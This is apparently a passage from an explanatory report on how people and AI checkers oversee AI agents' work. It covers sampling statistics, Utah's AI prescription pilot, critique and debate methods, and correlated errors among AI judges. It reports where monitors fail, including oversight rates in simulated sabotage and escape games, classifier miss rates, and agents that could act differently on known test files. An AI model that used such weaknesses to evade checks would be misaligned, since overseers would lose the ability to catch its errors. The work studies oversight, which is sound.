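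An overseer who relies on quick checks like these needs to know which faults each check would reveal, and to add other checks for the faults that matter most. The biology team was well placed to do this because its job was to test agents. A laboratory that just wants its results might try less hard to find out how an agent can go wrong. Passi worked on both the interviews and the laboratory study, so their similar conclusions are not entirely independent.

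### Patient messages with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that physicians missed when reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. The drafts came from generative AI, not from an agent acting on its own, but the physicians had to correct the text or send it, as people reviewing agents' work often do.

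According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the four errors were:

- a misspelt medication name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Five of the 20 noticed the problem in the message about the child.

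If at least 65% of physicians missed an error and no more than 45% sent the draft unchanged, then at least 20% edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the physician checked the medical advice. Hospitals that use the share of edited drafts to measure how carefully physicians review them could be badly misled.

The physicians' own impressions were no more reliable. In a survey after the exercise, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

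The experiment was small. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians came from 13 clinical sites, all in the Baltimore-Washington area. They might have taken more care with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a significant error, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The 80% catch rate assumed for the insurance clinician looks optimistic given these results, although reviewing denials is different work from reviewing patient messages. At a 35% catch rate, a clinician who checked 60 of the 400 files each day would find a wrong denial once every two or three days, instead of about once a day. Seven clinicians who checked all 400 would still miss about five of the eight wrong denials each day.

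## How much can be learned from checking a sample?

A clinician who can check only 60 of the day's 400 denials can still estimate how many of the other 340 are wrong, provided the 60 are picked at random and each is examined properly. Showing that an AI system is wrong less than 1% of the time takes about a week of such checks, but showing that it is wrong less than once in 10,000 files takes years.

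### What a run of clean checks proves

Suppose that a share $p$ of outputs contain an error and the overseer checks $n$ of them, chosen at random. Each check comes back clean with probability $1-p$, so all of them do with probability $(1-p)^n$. An overseer who finds no errors will want to know how high $p$ could still be. The usual answer rules out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

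$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the overseer checks 300 outputs and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this result cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 errors in 10,000 tasks.

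The limit depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the total amount of work, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A percentage is therefore a poor way to specify a sample. If a rule requires checking 5% of outputs, an overseer with 100 outputs checks five. Even if all five are correct, the error rate could be as high as 45%. An overseer with a million outputs has to check 50,000, which is more than most purposes need. The chart-review percentages for nurse practitioners have the same problem.

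The calculation so far assumes that the overseer notices every error in the checked work. If the overseer notices only a fraction $s$ of them, each check exposes an error with probability $ps$, and the limit becomes $3/(ns)$.

| Clean checks | Catch rate | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this allows in 10,000 tasks | Time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 30 hours |
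| 300 | 50% | 2% | 200 | 30 hours |
| 300 | 13.6% | About 7% | About 700 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 1 | 3,000 hours |
| 60,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 1 | 6,000 hours |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. An overseer who did no better could find no errors in 300 outputs even if the system got about one in 14 wrong. Without seeded errors or some other measure of the catch rate, an overseer can't tell which row of the table applies.

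For the insurance clinician, 3,000 hours is 500 six-hour days. The developer would probably have replaced the system long before the clinician finished.

Finding one error in 300 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and finding two raises it to 2.1%. Correcting those files does not lower the limit, because the sample is used to estimate errors in thousands of other files that nobody read. An overseer who fixes the error and records the sample as clean will understate how many errors those unread files may contain.

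The same arithmetic can help a lawyer decide how many contracts to read before relying on the AI for the rest, which the American Bar Association's advice on contract summaries doesn't specify. For the client with 3,000 contracts, reading 300 would take 150 hours. Even if all 300 summaries are accurate, nearly 30 of the 3,000 could still be wrong. That may be fine for a survey of renewal dates, but it is a lot of risk if one missed clause could sink a merger.

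### The documents nobody read

Lawyers already use samples to check a machine's work in *electronic discovery*, where each side in a lawsuit searches its emails and files for material the other side is entitled to see. A large company may have millions of documents to search. Its lawyers label some examples as relevant or irrelevant, a classifier uses these to score the rest, and nobody reads the documents with low scores. The other side wants to know how much relevant material those unread documents contain.

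In 2018 a federal court in Chicago set out a test for this in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about alleged price fixing by chicken producers. A party that used a classifier had to draw 3,000 documents at random:

- 500 that its reviewers had marked as relevant;
- 500 that its reviewers had read and marked as irrelevant;
- 2,000 that the classifier had excluded from review.

Someone who knew the subject of the case then judged all 3,000 documents without being told which group a document came from or how anyone had labelled it. This guards against automation bias, since a reviewer who knows the classifier rejected a document may expect to find nothing in it.

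The results give an estimate of *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Suppose a company has a million documents and the sample turns out as follows.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 475 | 95,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 100,000 | 500 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the classifier | 800,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 24,000 |

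The search found 95,000 of an estimated 121,000 relevant documents, a recall of 79%. Of the documents the classifier excluded, 97% were irrelevant, but the rest made up about a fifth of all the documents the other side should receive. An overseer who checks only the payments an AI agent has cleared can likewise overestimate how well it detects fraud. If fraud is rare, nearly all of those payments will be honest, even if the agent misses half of the fraud.

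The court's order treated a recall of 70% to 80% (the share of relevant documents found) as consistent with an adequate review, though it said the final judgement also depends on how many documents the search missed and what they contain. Courts can accept misses on this scale in discovery because the law requires only a reasonable search, and much of the missed material will repeat what the other side already has. But when an insurer wrongly refuses a patient's treatment, correct decisions in other cases do not help that patient.

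### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has built sampling into a medical service from the start. Since January 2026, under a waiver of state rules, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed requests to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces the doctors' role in three phases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a newer Utah pilot follows the same plan with fewer patients. In that pilot, the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments.

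| What doctors review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | Some prescriptions each week |
| Highest plausible error rate if the first phase is clean | 1.2% | 3% |
| Highest plausible error rate if the first two phases are clean | 0.24% | 0.5% |

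The limits in the last two rows come from the rule of three, assuming one decision per patient and doctors who catch every error. The real limits would therefore be higher.

News reports describe a stricter first phase for Doctronic than its contract does. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions *in each drug class*, and Medical Economics (2026) describes this as Doctronic's own requirement. The contract sets the number at 250 patients in total, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure. Both accounts could be true if the company chose to do more than the contract requires.

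The difference matters a lot for less common drugs. Suppose that blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding, make up 4% of renewals. A sample of 250 patients would then include about ten who take them. Even if the AI handled all ten correctly, its error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 26%. With 250 error-free reviews of blood thinners, the limit would be 1.2%. The contract lists at least nine classes of drugs, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would take at least 2,250 reviews.

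Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state had by then published results for the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time.
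- In the remaining 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.
- Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

The 97% is flattering to the AI because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the 91% that the first had not questioned. The second physician seems to have sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that a physician's agreement is an unreliable measure of whether a renewal is right. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good news for the AI,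 but it doesn't show that the renewals are right, because clinicians can agree with the AI and with each other and still be wrong.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's new dizziness, the physicians had no way to know about it, so they may have caught very few of these errors.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the 3% of renewals that neither physician endorsed were three out of 100, the true rate could be as high as almost 8%, compared with about 4% if they were 30 out of 1,000. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

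Clinicians can dispute a renewal that poses little danger. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report at about three months, reports that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But a clinician still had to authorise every request in this phase, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the AI and the clinicians working together and is little evidence of what the AI would do alone.

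Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that by July the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had already called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Reviewers checking a sample could measure how often the AI misses such chances only if they looked beyond the AI's own notes, for example by phoning some of the patients.

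Doctronic can answer that requiring a doctor to review every renewal also harms patients. In its proposal, the company points out that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. This is a good argument for automating renewals eventually, but it doesn't show that 250 patients are enough to start, or that checking a sample once a month is frequent enough afterwards. A patient with a wrong 30-day renewal could finish the pills before anyone reviewed the decision.

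### When sampling fails

Sampling leaves most of the work unread, so it suits work in which some errors are tolerable. Suppose the insurer somehow established that its AI was wrong only once in 10,000 files. At 400 files a day, it would still make an error about every 25 days. An insurer could accept that rate for badly worded letters, but a hospital could not accept it for deleted patient records. If a single error is intolerable, someone has to approve each such action beforehand, or the organisation has to make the action impossible. Utah's contract keeps controlled substances out of the system, and Doctronic's founders say they left out injectable drugs for safety. An organisation has to sort its work by stakes like this before it decides on a sample size.

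An overseer also learns little from a sample if the system has changed since the sample was taken. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned in connection with the Utah pilot that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at the start, according to TechTarget's summary of her argument.

Doctronic's results show how easily this could happen. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. If it removed exactly those referrals, the AI would renew about 81% of requests instead of 72%. A real adjustment would be less precise and could also let through some requests that a physician ought to see. The 91% agreement rate would not reveal this, because it covers only requests that the earlier version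 renewed. The company also hopes to add new drugs, and the existing sample contains no cases involving them. After either change, the count of clean checks should start again, at least for the work that changed.

Checking a sample every day can catch a large change quickly. Suppose an update raises the error rate of the insurer's AI from 0.1% to 2%. A clinician who checks 60 random files a day and catches 80% of errors has a 62% chance of finding a wrong denial on the first day, and about a 94% chance within three days. By then the AI will have issued about 24 wrong denials. If the clinician saved all the checking for the end of a month with 20 working days, the AI would have issued 160 by the time the checking began. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would be much harder to spot on either schedule.

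Sampling can also fail in a third way, when the worker knows which items will be checked. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators wrongly assumed that the laboratory results, which were accurate, also described emissions on the road.

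An AI agent could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. If the files for review come from a separate test account, the agent may handle them differently from real ones. If a developer corrects the system using only the files that reviewers saw, the system may improve only on similar files. In Utah the company knows in advance that its own physicians will review the first 250 patients. Later samples would be more convincing if someone outside the company chose the renewals at random after the AI had decided them.

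Even a random sample describes only ordinary use. Outside testers who tried to attack Doctronic's system found possible vulnerabilities, according to the state's status report. A random sample of honest patients would be unlikely to reveal them.

### Checking to measure and checking to deter

Random checks can also make people work more carefully, because they don't know which items will be checked. The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), he reports that telling villages they would certainly be audited, up from the usual chance of about 4%, reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

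An audit rate high enough to deter reviewers from skipping files may be too low to be useful for measuring quality. If skipping a file saves the reviewer $12 of effort and an audit always exposes it, auditing 1% of files deters skipping if the penalty is above $1,200. For the insurer, that is four audits a day. At that pace, it would take 75 days to reach the 300 error-free checks needed to put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate.

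The best files to audit for catching cheating may also differ from the best ones for estimating how much cheating there is. The US tax authority chooses most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious. This finds more cheating per audit, but treating those returns as typical would greatly exaggerate the total. The authority therefore also audits a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

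Audits can deter the people who review an AI agent's work or the company that sells it, but they improve the agent itself only if someone uses the results to correct, restrict or stop it.

An overseer can combine targeted and random checks, but should keep the results separate. If the insurance clinician spends 40 of the day's 60 checks on denials that involve old scans, where the AI often goes wrong, they will probably catch more errors than 40 random checks would. But the clinician can estimate how often the AI is wrong overall only from the other 20, chosen at random from all 400. At 20 a day, it takes 15 days to reach 300 random checks.

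## Can other AI systems do the checking?

The insurer could have a second AI system read all 400 of the day's denials and flag likely errors for the clinician. That system could get through every denial, so coverage would no longer be the main problem. The check's value would depend on the share of wrong denials it catches and on whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the first system.

Using other AI systems to check an agent's work is a form of scalable oversight, which rests on the idea that a person with help can often judge work that they could not judge alone. Finding a fault usually takes longer than confirming one that has been pointed out. In the fruit-fly analysis, the researchers had to go back over the agent's steps to discover that it had used a single fly. If another system had written "this average comes from one fly", they could have confirmed it in a minute.

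Checking also seems to be easier than doing for AI models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models that solved 60–74% of a set of hard problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76–91% of the time. Part of that gap is due to chance, because guessing gets half of all right-or-wrong questions right but solves almost none of the problems.

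### Adding a critic

In the simplest method, one model does the work, a second critiques it, and a judge reads both before deciding. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of this kind on code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than people working unaided, and evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

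Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, standing in for a human overseer, then judged whether the answer was right. The judge's score, out of 100, gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only the defence of the answer. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

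The critic and the first model also exchanged rebuttals, but these added little. In the three pairings where criticism helped, judges who saw only the opening critique agreed with judges who saw the whole exchange in 94–99% of cases. An organisation could therefore get most of the benefit from one critique per item.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge tested its objections. In one of the pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own verification in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human overseer who starts approving whatever the critic approves would presumably lose the benefit in the same way.

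A human overseer can catch more errors by reading an AI reviewer's comments as well as its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI reviewer accepted 28 wrong code changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have concluded that the task did not require the missing behaviour. A person could have caught up to 16 of the 28 by reading the reviews, but none from the approvals alone.

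### Two models argue and a person decides

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Proponents of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. One pair, for example, was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. In the main test, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued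 for one of the statements.

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

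Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the final score of 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to rule out luck. Judges' confidence helped somewhat in identifying which judgements to trust. Across the debate and group conditions, judgements made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

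The comparison with a single adviser is also weaker evidence against advisers than it looks, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the false statement as often as the true one. A persuasive adviser would therefore do as much harm as good. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. An adviser that is usually right and argues for what it has concluded might do much better.

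Results for AI judges are mixed, so an organisation can't assume that debate will still work if a cheaper model replaces the human judge. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Other formats may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse.

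### When the worker is much more capable than the overseer

Scalable oversight is meant for AI systems that outperform their overseers, so it matters how quickly it fails as that gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games in which one AI model tries to defeat another's oversight. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

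$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A chess player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. Oversight can be easier or harder than chess, so Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and evading oversight in each game. They then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when an AI is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% in detecting sabotaged code and 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt. Debate had the highest rate because better judges won more often but better debaters did not. However, a judge who picked a side at random would also be right about half the time.

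These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

The games are simplified, acting out an escape is very different from attempting one, and the estimates come from older models. Still, the estimates are a reason to doubt that a method which works when the overseer is slightly weaker will keep working when the overseer is much weaker.

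### Passing only the doubtful cases to a person

Critique and debate still need a judge for every item. A third method lets an automated checker decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this method at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models' answers to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or not. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed.

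The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people rated 75.1% correctly, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations worked best, raising the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made the participants less accurate.

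An insurer that passed on the same share of its 400 denials would send the clinician about 58, just under the 60 they can check in six hours. The weakness is that people review only the items the AI is unsure about. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about. These mistakes make up about three quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system, and better human reviewers would not have caught any of them.

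Claude Code's classifier involves people even less. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer one. The system returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

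Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. This fits the finding that people checked facts better when they saw evidence without the AI's reasoning. But a checker still needs the right evidence. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer once it could also see three relevant source passages. A second AI that reads only the first AI's summary of a patient's file would have little chance of noticing that the first had ignored a scan.

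### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

A computer can fully check some kinds of work. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in steps so small that a program can confirm that each one follows from the rules of logic. At ten seconds a line, a person reading six hours each workday would need about 30 years to finish it.

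Mathematicians certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they confirmed:

1. the formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it;
2. the code compiles without errors;
3. the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
4. the proof is valid.

Software did nearly all the work for the last three. Several independently written programs checked the proof, and dozens of people compiled the code for themselves. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had all 175,187 files checked at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the check (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

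The first item needed human judgement, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But the statement is only a few lines long, and experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The human time $t$ in the earlier formula no longer depends on the length of the work, since checking what the statement means takes as long for a proof of 17 million lines as for one of a hundred.

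Knowing that a proof is correct is different from understanding it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof was 265 pages long but still relied on 13 assumptions it did not prove outright. Claude agents also wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a project to do the same, compiled the code himself but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

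The same approach works for some software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), it once took 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

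Each proof covers only the property in its statement. For one library, the proof guarantees that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. The library could still calculate the wrong answer. A proof may also not match the program it is meant to cover. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems write the proofs and Lean checks them. Lean would reject a false proof, but if the translation were wrong, the proof would be about a slightly different program.

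Legal advice and diagnosis have no such checker because nobody can write down precisely what makes an answer correct. Suppose an insurer's rule says to deny an injection unless a scan from the past year shows nerve damage. A program could prove that the AI applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule is right for this patient, that the radiologist read the scan correctly, or that the file includes every relevant scan. Experts also often disagree about such cases, as the physicians in Utah did.

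A program can still check parts of this work, such as whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation matches the original. Those checks would have exposed several of the faults in *Lexos*, but someone would have had to judge whether *Liquid Dynamics* supported the argument.

### What if the checker has the same blind spots?

When no exact checker exists, the second check comes from another system that can be wrong, and it may be wrong about the same things. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time, since 10% of 10% is 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, if each misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

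$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.56 | 60 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

The two middle values come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested AI judges on choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small models. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. These figures cover every kind of mistake on one type of task, so the table only illustrates what such correlations could mean for missed errors.

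Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. With $n$ judges, the amount of independent evidence is roughly that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

judges. The ten small models are therefore worth about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading ones about 1.4.

Using a checker from a different company does not solve the problem of shared errors. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as leading models from the same company (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). The correlation between the errors of leading and small models was much lower, at 0.07. But a checker that makes different errors is less useful if it also makes many more of them. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

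The objection to AI checkers is most serious when the checker makes the same errors as the system that did the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. A model that checks answers against its own would mark those shared mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

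Shared errors also make it less useful for a checker to send its doubtful cases to a second checker, because the first is often confident when it makes these errors and so doesn't send them on. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one kind of AI judge repeated nearly all the confident errors of another. Sending the first judge's doubtful cases to the second therefore improved results only slightly.

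Sometimes an AI checker misses errors because it lacks information, rather than because its training resembles that of the system it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which Claude reviewed code from its own model family. It found all five textbook bugs every time. For bugs that could be recognised only by knowing the rules of a particular field, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Rates for reviewers from other model families varied just as widely. Giving the checker the relevant rule might help more than switching to a model from another family.

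### Why a flawed checker can still be worth using

The best reply to the objection that AI checkers are not independent of the worker is that human reviewers often miss far more. Even without that independence, an AI checker can improve on people who block 13.6% of dangerous commands. Google DeepMind's fact-checker beat a majority vote of people, and McAleese's AI critics found more bugs than unaided reviewers.

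Suppose the insurer's checker catches 90% of ordinary errors but, like the first AI, always overlooks old scans, and that old scans account for half of the eight wrong denials each day. The checker would flag between three and four of these denials. If the clinician reviews the flagged files and catches 80% of the errors in them, the two together would find about three, compared with about one for the clinician working alone. This assumes that the checker does not raise too many false alarms.

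Developers can also repair a blind spot once they know about it. After the safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier with simulated attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about what it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so these results don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

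These gains do not fully answer the objection. In the insurance example, the four denials involving old scans go out every day, always to the same kind of patient, and the checker's reports would not reveal the pattern. The measurements have a similar weakness, because researchers can score a checker only on errors that somebody has already identified. Any kind of fault that people and both AIs overlook will also be missing from the test.

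The clinician's random checks can reduce this risk if they include files the checker approved and if the clinician opens the original scans without seeing the checker's verdict.

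## What review ratio could be defended for AI agents?

An insurer that has an AI checker and takes random samples still has to decide how many files one clinician should answer for. Nobody has established a safe ratio for AI agents, and neither European nor UK law sets one. But a simple calculation shows that the number of outputs per overseer that could do serious harm matters more than the total. One overseer could reasonably cover 400 outputs a day if only a handful could do serious harm and those few get a full check, but could not cover even 20 if a mistake in any of them would be serious.

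### How far the comparison with professionals goes

Supervision ratios in law and medicine depend on who is being supervised. An anaesthesiologist can direct anaesthesia for four operations at once partly because a trained, licensed clinician stays with each patient and handles most problems alone. An AI agent has no licence to lose, works much faster, and may make the same mistake in every copy.

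Suppose 20 junior reviewers each handle 20 files a day, and one of them misreads a rule in a way that leads to the wrong decision on 1% of that person's files. Over a working year of 250 days, that reviewer makes 50 wrong decisions. An AI system that handled all 400 daily files with the same misreading would make 1,000.

The AI's fault is much easier to find, though. A supervisor who checks 60 random files a day and catches 80% of the errors in them has a 91% chance of finding an example of it within a five-day week, compared with 11% for the junior reviewer's fault. Once the developer fixes the AI's fault, the fix also reaches every copy at once. Random sampling is therefore especially valuable for AI work.

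People's abilities are also easier to predict than agents'. A partner who has seen a junior lawyer handle a difficult merger can usually trust the same lawyer to find a renewal date. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. Agents can also lose track of long tasks or respond differently when someone slightly rewords a request. So even when an agent does hard work well, an overseer can't assume that its easy work needs no checking.

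Agents have some advantages over people. For example, an insurer can test an AI system on 10,000 past cases before it decides a real one, which no hospital could do with a trainee. If experts had already settled the correct answers and the system got all 10,000 cases right, its error rate on similar cases would probably be below 0.03%.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that testing can go far enough, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance and because testing long sequences of actions is expensive. Their argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It is convincing for an agent that browses the web, writes code and sends emails, but less so for a system that checks one kind of request against one set of rules.

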